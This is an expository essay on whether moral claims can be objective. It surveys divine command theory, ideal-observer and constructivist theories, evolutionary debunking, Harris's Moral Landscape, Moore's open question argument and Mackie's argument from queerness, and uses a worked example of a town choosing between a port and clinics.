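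Her cases are evidence against the view that minding pain is just a reflex or a plan, but minding could still be a simpler attitude, an unreflective dislike that a baby could have too. This is close to what Street proposes. So it isn't always clear whether something is a feeling or a stance. Elizabeth Tropman avoids part of this difficulty by defining a moral fact as objective if it does not depend *only* on some actual or hypothetical agent's attitudes to the thing in question or to its moral status. For a utilitarian, the wrongness of an act depends on how much happiness the alternatives would have produced as well as on how anyone feels, so it counts as objective. But if the badness of a pain consists entirely in the sufferer's disliking it, that badness is not objective by Tropman's definition.

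### Whose stance must not matter?

"Whatever anyone thinks" leaves open who counts as anyone. Several theories make moral truth depend on somebody's stance, and they differ in whose.

| Theory | Whose stance makes slavery wrong | Would slavery still be wrong if every human being approved of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subjectivism | The speaker's or, in another version, the agent's | No |
| Group-relative theories | The society's | No |
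| Divine command theory | God's | Yes, if God still forbade it |
| Ideal-observer theory | That of an imagined judge who is impartial and knows all the facts | Yes, if the judge would still disapprove |
| Constructivism | That of people who have reasoned correctly from their values, or who are seeking principles they can all accept | Yes, if the approval rested on bad reasoning |
| Stance-independent realism | Nobody's | Yes |

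People often test for objectivity with the question in the last column, which excludes only the first two theories. Subjectivism is also the version of stance-dependence that people tend to attack, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that no professional philosopher thinks morality is like choosing a favourite flavour of ice cream.

### God's commands

Divine command theorists hold that slavery is wrong because God forbids it. This goes further than saying that God knows slavery is wrong and tells us so, which any believer in a good God could accept. The encyclopedia article *Euthyphro Dilemma* describes a simple version in which God's commands are the basis of all moral obligations but nothing else in morality. Other philosophers have proposed God's intentions, desires or emotions as the basis instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Command Theory*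 lists Thomas Aquinas, Robert Adams and Philip Quinn among the theory's defenders.

Defenders of the theory that moral values are grounded in God usually call it objective, and many of their critics call it subjective. The Christian philosopher William Lane Craig, in *Theistic Ethics and Mind Dependence*, takes "objective" to mean mind-independent. He begins his reply to the objection that God is a mind by saying that values grounded in God are at least independent of human minds. The Secular Frontier's *What Are Objective Moral Values and Duties, Anyway?* counts a truth as subjective if it depends on the subjective states of one person, who may be "either a human or God", and by that rule the theory is subjective.

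Moral Apologetics' *If God Is the Source of Morality* appeals to a definition by the atheist Shafer-Landau, on which objective moral judgements are true independently of what "any human being" thinks of them. A truth that depends on God could satisfy that definition. But Kantymir (2016), in *Varieties of Objectivity*, quotes a stricter one from the same Shafer-Landau book, on which objective moral standards are not made true by endorsement from any "actual or hypothetical perspective". God's perspective would seem to be one of those, so on this definition a standard that is correct because God endorses it would not be objective.

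The best-known problem for the theory goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. In the modern version given by Craig's organisation, Reasonable Faith, the question is whether something is good because God wills it, or God wills it because it is good.

If God's will makes things good, then God could have willed that we hate one another, and we would have been obliged to do so. Believers who call God good would also be saying only that God does what God wills, so it is hard to see what they are praising. If God instead wills things because they are good, then they are good independently of God. This second answer is a problem for those who think that morality depends on God, but not for someone who wants only stance-independent moral truth, because God would then forbid slavery for reasons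 that already make it wrong.

Some defenders of divine command theory accept that cruelty would have been right if God had commanded it. Adams modified the theory so that only the commands of a *loving* God create obligations. Others say that God's commands create our duties, while God's nature is the standard of value. On this view God could not have commanded hatred, because God is essentially loving. Reasonable Faith's *M. Huemer's Criticism of Divine Command Theory* compares using God as the model of goodness to deciding which prehistoric creatures were human. Scientists have no agreed definition of "human", but they can take us as the model and ask how closely a fossil resembles us.

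Critics then apply Socrates' question to God's nature. Is generosity good because God is generous, or is God good because he is generous? A defender can say that explanations have to stop somewhere and that God is a fitting place to stop. An atheist can reply that one could just as well stop at generosity. Critics can also ask whether the commands are still needed. If a loving God forbids slavery because of what it does to people, what it does to people may be enough to make it wrong. Defenders can answer that a duty is something we owe to someone, and that without a commander there would be good and bad but no obligation.

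Divine command theory may be stance-independent about values, but it isn't about duties. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* defines a stance as an attitudinal "state or activity". God's nature is neither, and God doesn't choose it, so values grounded in it could qualify. But commanding is an activity, so duties that exist because God issued a command depend on a stance. When Michael Huemer objected that divine command theory is not objectivist, Reasonable Faith answered that moral values are rooted in the divine nature, which is a fair answer about values but doesn't cover duties.

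### Imagined judges and constructed truths

Ideal-observer theorists replace God with a hypothetical observer. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is wrong if an observer who knew everything and was disinterested and dispassionate would disapprove of it. Firth called this an objectivist theory, because slavery could be wrong even if no such observer ever lived. Hewitt classes ideal-observer theory as realist. Cuneo's definition implies that it isn't, because the definition covers stances that somebody would take as well as those people actually take.

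Socrates' question applies here too. The observer might disapprove of slavery because it is wrong, in which case the observer reliably detects its wrongness but does not create it. If instead the disapproval makes slavery wrong, one can ask why that disapproval should matter to anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of someone about to steal a newspaper, a theft that an ideal observer would disapprove of and drunken Vikings would cheer. Both are facts about how imaginary people would respond, and calling the first one "moral wrongness" does not give the thief a reason to care more about it than about the second.

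A natural solution is to make the judge an idealised version of the person who has to decide. You have some reason to care what you would think if you were fully informed and had reflected properly. But your idealised self and mine might disagree, so an act could be right relative to you and wrong relative to me. This theory then faces the same puzzles about disagreement and progress as group-relative theories, but between individuals.

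Constructivists think that moral truths result from a procedure of reasoning, but they disagree about what the procedure is. T. M. Scanlon thinks an act is wrong if it is disallowed by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Korsgaard appeals to laws that people give themselves. Street thinks that what you ought to do follows from the values you already have, once you have made them consistent with one another and with the facts, so you can be badly wrong about what you ought to do. Hewitt describes Street's example that most people who stopped valuing their family would be making a mistake by the standard of everything else they value. Street thinks no stronger kind of mistake is possible. Hewitt classes this view as antirealism because the procedure starts from normative judgements, and nothing outside the whole set of them makes any of them true.

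Suppose someone values torturing people for fun, and this is consistent with all their other values. A realist can say the torturer is mistaken, but on Street's view it seems they may not be. Hopster defends a kind of objectivity for constructivists, which he calls standpoint-invariance. Roughly, a moral judgement is objective in this sense if it holds from every evaluative standpoint, even though attitudes make it true. Constructivists could then have moral truths that are universal but not stance-independent. Whether any judgement against torture is standpoint-invariant depends on whether someone could consistently value torturing people for fun.

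### Theories that pass the definitions anyway

Simon Blackburn thinks that moral statements express attitudes, but he also says that kicking dogs would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. He takes that sentence to express a further attitude, disapproval of people who would kick dogs if everyone else thought it acceptable. Hewitt replies that Blackburn is still an antirealist, because he uses the realist's sentences without believing in moral facts outside our judgements. So asking people whether they accept the words "true whatever anyone thinks" won't reliably identify those who believe in stance-independent truth.

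Stephen Finlay's theory raises a different difficulty. It holds that moral words are relative to ends and that the conversation determines which end is relevant. "Slavery is wrong" might mean, roughly, that slavery gets in the way of people's living free from suffering. Once that end is fixed, slavery gets in its way regardless of anyone's attitudes. Foster and Schroeder point out that the theory therefore satisfies both Rea's definition and Enoch's. Some acts have the relevant moral property, they can have it without anyone holding beliefs about it, and in most conversations it is true to say that attitudes make no difference.

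Attitudes do affect which goal the conversation is about. If slaveholders among themselves use "wrong" to mean what gets in the way of profit, they can truly say that slavery is not wrong, and their claim is as independent of attitudes as an abolitionist's. Finlay counts his own theory as realist, but Foster and Schroeder predict that Rea and Enoch would both be happy to exclude it from realism and hadn't imagined such a theory.

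Laura and François Schroeter do exclude it, by requiring that a moral term pick out one specific property whoever uses it. This requirement must be applied with care, because "ought" also has non-moral uses, as in "you ought to take the earlier train". *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) makes a related point about rival communities with different evaluative words. It grants Timothy Williamson's claim that both could be stating mind-independent truths, but argues that such truths are easy to come by and that realists also wanted something more, which has to do with how to act.

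### The case from how things seem

The realist who opened the 2025 debate argued by elimination. A moral statement can fail to be stance-independently true in only three ways: it is neither true nor false, it is false, or it is true only because of what somebody thinks. "Torturing people is wrong" doesn't seem to fit any of these, so it seems to be true independently of anyone's stance.

This relies heavily on how things seem, and the realist defended that. You think there is a table in front of you because there appears to be one. Any proof that a statement and its negation cannot both be true relies at some point on how things seem. If appearances justify those beliefs until someone gives a good reason for doubt, they should justify moral beliefs too. People have mistaken intuitions, for instance about probability, but the realist argued that we discover these mistakes by relying on other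 intuitions.

The three options cover every way of failing, but the third contains very different theories. It is odd to think that torture is wrong because the torturer's neighbours dislike it, but less odd to think it is wrong because no one could reasonably accept principles that permit it. Some participants in the debate reported that nothing seemed stance-independently wrong to them, and one found it obvious that goals are not the kind of thing that can be correct.

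Even people who are certain that torture is wrong may have no clear impression of whether its wrongness depends on what anyone thinks or feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, common sense may not include a firm view about this. The entry also points out that we happily defer to experts about plate tectonics but are uneasy about someone who believes an act is wrong only because an expert said so, which suggests that we don't treat moral truths as independent of what people think or feel. Even a strong intuition can be weak evidence. Many people expect a ball shot out of a curved tube to keep curving, but it goes straight, as Newton's laws predict, and physicists don't count the mistaken intuition as evidence against those laws.

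Another reply is that we can check some intuitions but not others. If you doubt that a table is there, you can put a cup on it. Nobody has found a comparable test for whether torture is wrong. A realist can rightly answer that the cup test also depends on appearances, but a long record of consistent appearances that let us predict new ones is better evidence than a single appearance. Moral intuitions can also be consistent, but they don't seem to yield predictions that could fail.

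### Evolutionary debunking

The most serious challenge comes from an argument about where moral beliefs come from. Street gave an influential version in 2006. Parents who felt that they ought to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, and this would have been so whether or not there was any truth about what parents ought to do. The argument generalises from such cases:

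1. Natural selection had a large influence on which moral judgements people are inclined to make.
2. It favoured judgements that helped people to survive and reproduce, whether or not they were true.
3. If moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, there is no reason to expect the helpful judgements to be the true ones.
4. So it would be a remarkable coincidence if our moral judgements were mostly true, and we have no good grounds for trusting them.

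This conclusion is about what we can know, so there could still be stance-independent moral truths that evolution gave us no means of finding. On a stronger version of the argument, if evolution explains all our moral beliefs, then moral facts explain nothing and we have no reason to posit them. Either version would weaken the appeal to how things seem. If torture would seem objectively wrong to people whether or not it was, the fact that it seems so is poor evidence that it is.

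Realists often reply that the argument proves too much, since evolution also gave us the capacity for logic and arithmetic. But someone who saw three lions enter a cave and two leave, and concluded that the cave was empty, would be in danger because the conclusion was false. It is much harder to say how the falsity of a moral belief would endanger anyone.

A better reply is that evolution gave people general intelligence, and they used it to work out moral truths, just as they worked out that there are infinitely many primes. This would explain why many people believe that strangers on the other side of the world matter as much as their neighbours, a belief that natural selection seems unlikely to favour. But a debunker can attribute such beliefs to culture, or to a desire to make our evolved feelings consistent. The reply also assumes that reasoning leads to moral truth, whereas in mathematics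 we have independent evidence that our methods work.

Street concludes that moral truth depends on our attitudes. If what you ought to value follows from what you do value, then evolution helped shape the truths about what we ought to do by shaping our values, and there is no coincidence to explain. Theists can give a different answer, because a God who wanted people to know right from wrong could have arranged for evolution to produce mostly true moral beliefs.

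Rawlette can say that we observe the badness of pain directly, and that evolution explains why it has to *feel* bad. The surgeon Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for leprosy patients who could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. The devices warned patients when they were injuring themselves, but the patients carried on, and a colleague told Brand that the signal would have to hurt. If Rawlette is right, the argument does not undermine the belief that suffering is bad. But that would not be enough to vindicate the belief that keeping a perfectly contented slave is wrong, which many people hold with just as much certainty.

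## Can facts about consequences make moral claims objective?

On the consequence reading, a moral claim is objective if it states what an act does to something measurable. "Slavery is wrong", for example, would be a claim about how much suffering slavery causes, which researchers could investigate much as they investigate rainfall. This reading is tempting if people can observe that suffering is bad, as Rawlette thinks.

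It takes three steps to turn a moral question into a measurable one:

1. Choose a quantity, such as suffering, well-being or the number of satisfied desires.
2. Define "right" by that quantity. For instance, the right act might be whichever of the available acts leads to the most well-being.
3. Find out which act scores best.

The last step is ordinary empirical work, and people can get it wrong. The blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) retells an example from the philosopher Peter Railton about Lonnie, a dehydrated tourist who can drink either milk or water. Water will make him feel better and milk will make him feel worse, whatever he believes or wants, and he can learn this from experience. But these facts determine what Lonnie should drink only once someone has chosen a quantity to judge the outcomes by. If that quantity is satisfied cravings and he craves milk, he should drink the milk, even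 though it will make him feel worse.

### Two policies and one set of facts

Suppose a town can afford either a new port or a network of clinics. Its people belong to four groups of equal size. Economists predict how well each group would fare on a scale from 0 to 10, and everybody accepts the predictions. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Port | Clinics |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | 9 | 6 |
| Dockers | 8 | 6 |
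| Shopkeepers | 7 | 5 |
| Farm labourers | 2 | 5 |
| **Total well-being** | **26** | **22** |
| **Well-being of the worst-off group** | **2** | **5** |

Two councillors could accept every number in the table and still vote differently because they disagree about what makes a policy right. One who thinks the right policy is the one that produces the most total well-being would vote for the port, while one who thinks it is the one under which the worst-off group does best would vote for the clinics.

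More accurate measurement wouldn't settle their disagreement. If a new study found that the port would leave the labourers at 1 instead of 2, the port would still have the higher total, 25 to 22, and the clinics would still do more for the worst off. Both verdicts are objective under the consequence reading, since it is a fact that the port maximises the total and that the clinics do most for the worst off. Some philosophers hold that moral questions have answers only relative to a standard, such as total welfare or the welfare of the worst off.

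The choice of standard also affects what the economists have to measure. They can add up the scores only if one point of well-being is the same amount for a merchant as for a labourer, but to compare the worst-off groups they only need to know who would be worse off than whom.

People tend to overlook this choice when they already agree on a purpose. The writer Richard Carrier uses the example of traffic laws, which each culture invents for itself. Some traffic systems are still objectively better than others by the standard people invented them for, which is to get everyone where they are going with as few collisions as possible. A country can choose either side of the road, as long as everyone there drives on the same side. But even traffic engineers face a trade-off, because a lower speed limit prevents collisions but makes journeys longer. Crash statistics alone don't determine how many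 minutes of delay a prevented collision is worth.

### Sam Harris and the value premise

The neuroscientist Sam Harris defended a version of the consequence reading in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) and summarized his argument in *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape* (2011). He argues that values depend on conscious minds, because only conscious minds can experience well-being or suffering, and that minds and their experiences are natural phenomena that obey the laws of nature. He concludes that there must be right and wrong answers to moral questions, and that scientists could in principle find them.

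In *The Moral Landscape*, Harris pictures the range of possible experience as a landscape with peaks of flourishing and valleys of misery. He allows that there may be many peaks, and that two people might disagree about which one to aim for. But most of the landscape is not a peak, and he is confident that the Taliban are not moving people towards one.

Harris also uses "science" very broadly. In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris (2014) says that a plumber who tests the pressure in a pipe is running an experiment. He also admits that his book's subtitle has become "an albatross". He cares about whether there are moral truths, and he doesn't mind if readers prefer not to call the search for them science.

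The main criticism of the book is that Harris assumed the crucial premise instead of discovering it. In *Science Cannot Determine Human Values*, Earp (2016) reduces the argument to two premises, that morality is all about improving the well-being of conscious creatures and that scientists can find out the facts about well-being. The second is plausible, but the first is a value judgement that no experiment supports. Earp concludes that Harris is doing traditional moral philosophy with the help of some facts.

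People who agree with Harris about what matters can still make this criticism. A philosopher writing on the blog Philosophy, et cetera (2010) shares his view that the collective good is what fundamentally matters, but calls it "a controversial moral claim" that needs a defence. In *The Facts Fetish*, a review of Harris's book, Thomas Nagel agreed that there is moral truth and thought it obvious that a world where everyone is as miserable as possible is worse than one where everyone is happy. But in his view, Harris's conclusions about right and wrong rest almost entirely on one old moral premise, the utilitarian one, together with some common sense about human life, and the brain research adds very little.

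### The analogy with health

Harris replied that critics could make the same complaint about medicine. No experiment shows that people should value health. Health has no unit of measurement, and its definition depends on context. A man who can jump only 30 inches has no reason to see a neurologist, but a professional basketball player who could jump 40 inches last month but now manages only 30 probably does. Doctors still know a great deal about health, and nobody thinks medicine is unscientific because it assumes that health is worth having. Harris thinks scientists in every field rely on values in this way, since they have to care about evidence and logical consistency before they can do science.

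In 2013 Sam Harris offered $2,000 for the best attempt to refute his book *The Moral Landscape* in under 1,000 words, and $20,000 if an essay changed his mind. The philosopher Russell Blackford, who had written a critical review of the book, judged well over 400 entries. He chose Ryan Born's essay, which appears in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (Harris, Blackford and Born 2014).

Born argued that neither comparison works. Scientists can value logic and evidence without knowing which theories are true, but someone who assumes that well-being is the only thing good in itself, and that people ought to maximise it, has already answered the most basic questions in ethics. It is hard to conceive of a medicine that doesn't aim at health, but philosophers have developed several moral theories that don't aim to maximise well-being, including theories based on virtues. Born thought that a science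 of morality should have to work out the correct moral theory, just as physicists had to work out the correct theory of the physical world.

Born did not change Harris's mind. Harris replied that Born was demanding something of ethics that no science can provide, since physicists can't justify logic by doing physics. He argued that the assumption about well-being still leaves people to discover where the peaks are. He also doubted that the rival theories really compete with his, writing that nobody would defend Kant's rules if following them reliably made everyone miserable. And he thought that anyone who denies that "the worst possible misery for everyone" is bad isn't making sense.

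That last claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help anyone choose between standards. In the town, the worst possible misery would result from a policy that gives every group a score of 0. That policy comes last by both total well-being and the welfare of the worst off, so people who favour either standard can reject it. Blackford similarly asked in his report on the contest whether agreeing that universal agony is bad commits us to maximising total, or perhaps average, well-being.

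Totals and averages can rank policies differently when a policy affects how many people there are. Suppose the port would also attract a fifth group of the same size, whose members would score 3, without changing anyone else's score. The total would rise from 26 to 29, and the average would fall from 6.5 to 5.8. Harris compares puzzles about population to Zeno's paradoxes, which didn't make anyone seriously doubt that things move. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that there are any moral truths, but it doesn't settle whether the newcomers would make the port a better or worse policy.

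His remark about Kant's rules is likewise evidence only that consequences matter, not that nothing else does. Nagel observes that most secular opponents of utilitarianism agree that happiness is good and suffering is bad, but add that it may also matter to reduce arbitrary inequality and protect individual liberty, even when this doesn't increase total welfare. Harris dismissed John Rawls's theory of justice on the grounds that it separates justice from well-being altogether. Nagel calls this "completely clueless", because saying that a just society need not maximise total welfare is very different from saying that it could be bad for everybody. The clinics, for example, produce less total welfare than the port, but they aren't bad for everybody in the town.

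The analogy with health is better than its critics suggest, though it supports less than Harris needs. It shows that there can be facts about a concept even if it is vague, hard to measure and dependent on context. In *Of Goodness and Healthiness*, the philosopher Paul Bloomfield had already compared goodness with health for a more modest purpose, which was to show that moral properties are no more suspect than others whose existence everyone takes for granted. But doctors face the same choice as the town council. If the scores in the table measured health, a health minister could not learn from a clinical trial whether to aim for the highest total or to help the sickest first. Nor can a patient learn from a trial whether six more months of life are worth the pain of the treatment.

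Carrier, who thinks Harris has answered the criticism poorly, proposes another way to choose the quantity using evidence. People can be wrong about what they want most. Someone who claims to value money above everything probably values it for what it buys, and a therapist could show them that chasing money is keeping them from things they care about more. Carrier therefore treats the question of which values a person should have as an empirical one about what would satisfy that person most deeply. He concedes that the answer might differ from one person to another. If the merchants, when fully informed, most want prosperity and the labourers most want security, psychologists could establish both facts without settling what the town should build. The proposal also assumes that people ought to pursue what they most want, which is another value premise.

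### Moore's open question argument

Harris can avoid needing a value premise by making the connection between facts and values a matter of meaning. In his reply to Born, he says that "You shouldn't lie" is synonymous with saying that lying complicates people's lives, ruins reputations and undermines trust. If statements about what we should do are simply statements about well-being, the moral conclusion follows from the facts alone.

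The best-known argument against such definitions is more than a century old. Moore (1903), in *Principia Ethica*, directed it at every attempt to define "good" in other terms. With pleasure as the example, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose that "good" means the same as "pleasant".
2. Then "This is pleasant, but is it good?" asks the same thing as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?" Anyone who wondered about the answer would be showing that they didn't understand the words.
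3. But people who understand both words perfectly well can wonder whether something pleasant is good. The question is open.
4. So "good" does not mean the same as "pleasant".
5. We can repeat the test with any other proposed definition, and the question will be open each time.
6. So nobody can define "good" in other terms. It stands for something simple and indefinable.

For comparison, someone who wonders whether a triangle has three sides does not know what a triangle is. Moore tried the test on a more sophisticated definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. This definition doesn't count everything people want as good, since a smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't. But one can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and Moore thought this question was as intelligible as asking whether the thing itself is good.

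Moore made clear that his argument is about meaning. He granted that what we desire to desire might in fact always be good, and denied only that this could be true by definition. By the same reasoning, the policy with the highest total well-being might always be the right one, but not by definition.

The blog post *Some objective moral truths?* (Harry, 2013) offered "Human suffering is bad" as an example of an objective moral truth. One commenter objected that this was a tautology, like saying that bad things are bad. Another replied that this would make genuine moral disagreement impossible. A third pointed out that ascetics seem to believe suffering is not bad. If the sentence were a tautology, ascetics would be misusing a word. It seems more accurate to say that they hold a view about suffering that is probably false. "Suffering is bad" can't be both a discovery about the world and true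 by definition.

Still, Moore's argument would rule out too many definitions. *Reductionism in Ethics* (Heathwood 2013) gives the example of the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief. People can wonder whether someone with a justified true belief really has knowledge, but philosophers rejected the theory only when they found cases of justified true belief that were not knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* describes a related objection, that by Moore's test a completely successful definition would always look uninformative. If a correct definition can be surprising, an open question doesn't prove that a definition is wrong. Frank Jackson and Stephen Finlay have both defended definitions of moral terms in natural terms that are supposed to be correct without being obvious.

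Many philosophers nonetheless feel that Moore had noticed a real problem. R. M. Hare suggested that definitions like these leave out the use of "good" to commend things. If "good" meant "something we desire", calling a desired thing good would only repeat that we desire it, and we couldn't use the word to recommend it.

### Could "good" be like "water"?

Other naturalists, who think that moral facts are natural facts, accept Moore's point about meaning but deny that it matters. People knew what "water" meant long before chemists discovered, by investigation, that water is H2O. Someone could understand both terms and still wonder whether water is H2O. Similarly, "good" might name a natural property even if we couldn't learn which one from the word's meaning.

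Naturalists have several reasons to want moral facts to be identical to natural facts. If two situations are alike in every other respect, they must be alike morally. It would be absurd to say that two plantations were identical, including in what everyone there thought, but that only one was wrong. Heathwood points out that this is easy to explain if moral facts are facts of some other kind, but mysterious if they are something extra. An identity would also answer debunkers who say that moral facts explain nothing. If wrongness is a natural property that explains things, it is no more dispensable to explanation than water is.

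Richard Boyd believes that there are largely stance-independent moral truths, and that ordinary moral reasoning is often a reliable way to learn about them. He thinks that "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates how people use the word, as H2O regulates the use of "water". People notice the property's effects, correct one another and defer to those who know more, so over time the things they call good tend to be the things that have the property. He doesn't expect this property to be as simple as pleasure. Adams (2003) explains in *Anticonsequentialism and Transcendence* that for Boyd, ethical terms refer mostly to clusters of mutually supporting properties that are too complex for a reductive definition. This helps with a problem for simpler accounts of what goodness is. If knowledge and pleasure are both good, it seems arbitrary to say that goodness is the property of being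 either one or the other.

Railton proposes, more specifically, that moral rightness is what people would rationally approve of if they were fully informed and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. He offers this as a reform of how we use the word "right", so he doesn't have to show that it is what people already mean. But a councillor who cares most about the labourers could ask why equal interests should get equal weight when some people are so much worse off, and that looks like a moral question.

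Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that "good" doesn't refer in the way "water" does. Their objection adapts Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water is not H2O", they aren't contradicting us, because their word refers to something else. Suppose that total well-being regulates the use of "right" on Earth, while the welfare of the worst off regulates it on Moral Twin Earth. Visitors from there look at our town's figures and say it would be right to build the clinics and wrong to build the port. If "right" worked like "water", they would just be talking about a different property. But it seems obvious that they disagree with us about what the town should do.

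The objection is aimed at causal theories of what moral words refer to. As Väyrynen, in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, puts it, such theories are plausible for proper names and for words like "water", but the objection is that they fail for moral terms. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) reports that naturalists of Boyd's school have struggled to make sense of genuine moral disagreement. They could say that the visitors disagree with us only in attitude, as some relativists say of Ana and Ben, but this is an awkward position for people who hoped to show that moral disputes are about facts. Heathwood mentions another difference between goodness and water. Chemists could begin with samples of water, which anyone can see and touch, and there doesn't seem to be anything comparable in ethics. (Rawlette would offer pain as a sample of badness.)

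These objections count against one way of connecting moral words to natural properties, and others may do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral realism concludes that few philosophers now think we can know in advance that no identity between moral and natural properties will succeed, though that is far from having found one.

### Nagel's demand

Nagel thinks people who search for a natural property misunderstand what objective values would be. In his 1979 lecture *The Limits of Objectivity* (The Tanner Lectures on Human Values, 2024), he said that "if any values are objective, they are objective values, not objective anything else".

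Nagel illustrates this with two patients in hospital with severe burns from a fire. One understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how his neighbour's pain could give him any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful as his own and that awfulness is the reason. No further fact about nerves, evolution or the meaning of "bad" would strengthen that reason.

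Mackie objected that objective values would have to be very strange, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel replied that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who looks at the matter impartially has reason to want the pain to stop, not an additional thing. Mackie answered that we shouldn't believe in reasons of this kind because they aren't needed to explain anything that happens. Nagel considers this the wrong test, because the claim that there is a reason to relieve pain is about value and was never meant to explain events. He thinks naturalists who argue that moral facts do explain events should have rejected the test instead.

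A naturalist can reply that Nagel's demand begs the question. Water is no less real for being H2O, and if rightness is a natural property, then facts about that property are objective moral facts. This is a good reply if the identity is true. But to find out whether it is, people would have to decide whether the port or the clinics would be right, which they can't do by consulting the table. Boyd can agree, since he thinks we discover what "good" refers to partly by continuing to argue about ethics.

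The two sides can therefore agree on a lot. Nagel doesn't object to measurement, and he credits Harris with seeing that facts about what makes people happy or miserable bear on what we should do. Harris can admit that he didn't discover in a laboratory that well-being is what matters, and by 2014 he was calling this a basic intuition. Followers of Moore can accept that the right policy is always the one with the highest total, and naturalists can accept that this isn't what "right" means. The two sides still disagree about what would make one choice of quantity correct. Nagel says it would be a truth about value and nothing else, while Boyd and Railton expect it to be a natural fact.

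## Must it give reasons to people who do not care?

Suppose the councillors settle their argument, and it is an objective fact that building the clinics is right. A merchant who would have gained more from the port could accept this and still ask why he should vote for the clinics, since he doesn't care about the farm labourers. On the reason-giving reading, the fact is objective only if he has a reason to vote for the clinics whatever he wants.

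A categorical reason is one that a person has regardless of their desires and goals. Most advice, by contrast, depends on the person's purposes. If you tell a traveller she should take the 5.15 train and she answers that she isn't going home tonight, you take the advice back. Kant called this kind of instruction a hypothetical imperative. "Don't murder children" is a categorical imperative. Nobody takes it back on learning that the murderer enjoys murdering and wants nothing that he could get by stopping.

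### Mackie's argument from queerness

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie wrote that most people who make ordinary moral judgements implicitly claim "to be pointing to something objectively prescriptive", and that these claims are all false. Something is prescriptive if it requires people to act in a certain way, and objectively prescriptive if the requirement exists whether or not any person or society has laid it down.

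His best-known argument is the argument from queerness, where "queer" means strange. *Mackie's Argument from Queerness for Nihilism* (2018), a set of lecture notes, compares it to the case against phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought all flammable things release when they burn. Nothing does what phlogiston would have to do, so there is no phlogiston. On the usual interpretation, Mackie argues in the same way:

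1. If moral values existed, they would be objectively prescriptive.
2. Nothing in the world is objectively prescriptive. Such a thing would be utterly unlike anything else we know of.
3. So moral values do not exist.

Mackie gave two illustrations of what the world would have to contain. One was Plato's Form of the Good, which anyone who knows it is bound to pursue, because it has "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it". The other came from the eighteenth-century philosopher Samuel Clarke, who thought that a situation could itself demand a certain action. Richard Joyce's *Mackie's arguments for the moral error theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a person could recognise one of Clarke's demands and ignore it, which is impossible with Plato's Good. Joyce thinks the argument is better if it is about demands. That also fits Mackie's 1982 statement that objective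 prescriptions would give reasons "independent of that agent's desires or purposes".

Mackie accepted some talk of reasons that don't depend on what a person wants. If a stranger is writhing in agony and you could help, he thought it natural to say that you have a reason to help even if you don't want to. But he thought an institution makes this way of talking legitimate. By an institution he meant a practice with rules that its adherents follow and enforce, such as chess or promising, and he added that logic never commits anyone to joining one. He rejected the idea of a requirement that holds outside every institution.

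Philosophers usually take Mackie to have concluded that nothing is morally wrong. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* (Berker 2019) argues that he denied only that moral values are objective, and thought that they exist but depend on our own concerns. By Berker's count, Mackie states 46 times in the book that there are no objective values, and never that there are no moral values. He also spends the second half of the book working out a theory of right and wrong. Gilbert Harman joked that this was like proving that God does not exist and then considering "whether He is wise and loving". On Berker's interpretation, the two halves of the book are consistent. The main difficulties for this interpretation are that Mackie called himself a moral sceptic, and that he never directly answered his own question about whether his view makes all affirmative moral judgements false. If Berker is right, Mackie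 could say that slavery is wrong and deny only that its wrongness is objective.

One can resist Mackie's argument by denying that morality involves objective prescriptions, or by denying that such prescriptions are too strange to exist. In *Debate*, the post that opened the online debate about realism, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) takes the second approach, arguing that the world already contains things as different as energy, consciousness and mathematical facts, and that some facts aren't physical at all. For example, it is impossible for a bachelor to be married, and this was true before the universe existed. This is a good answer to someone who distrusts moral facts because they aren't made of atoms. But Mackie found objective prescriptions strange because they would require people to do things, and the impossibility of a married bachelor doesn't require anyone to do anything.

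David Lewis thought there may be no definite answer to whether values must be objectively prescriptive. Strictly speaking, he said, Mackie is right and there are no genuine values. Loosely speaking, we could use the name "value" for something that "deserves it imperfectly", such as what people are disposed to value under suitable conditions. He thought the choice between speaking strictly and loosely was mainly a matter of temperament.

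### Foot and the rules of etiquette

We don't withdraw "you should not keep slaves" when a slaveholder says he doesn't care. Philippa Foot showed in 1972 that this doesn't prove morality supplies categorical reasons, because we treat etiquette and club rules the same way. The etiquette of the time required a third-person reply to an invitation written in the third person, even from someone who thought the rule was nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room need not take this back on learning that the member is resigning tomorrow and would be delighted to be thought an iconoclast.

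Rules of etiquette apply to people whatever they want, but few would say that this gives someone who rejects the rules a reason to obey them. In a passage reproduced in Hauptli's *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"* (2013), Foot writes that considerations of etiquette have no "automatic reason-giving force". She thought the same was true of morality.

| Statement | Does it apply to someone who doesn't care? | Does it automatically give that person a reason? |
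|---|---|---|
| "You should take the 5.15 train." | No | No |
| "You should answer in the third person." | Yes | No |
| "You should not keep slaves" (Foot in 1972) | Yes | No |
| "You should not keep slaves" (Kant) | Yes | Yes |

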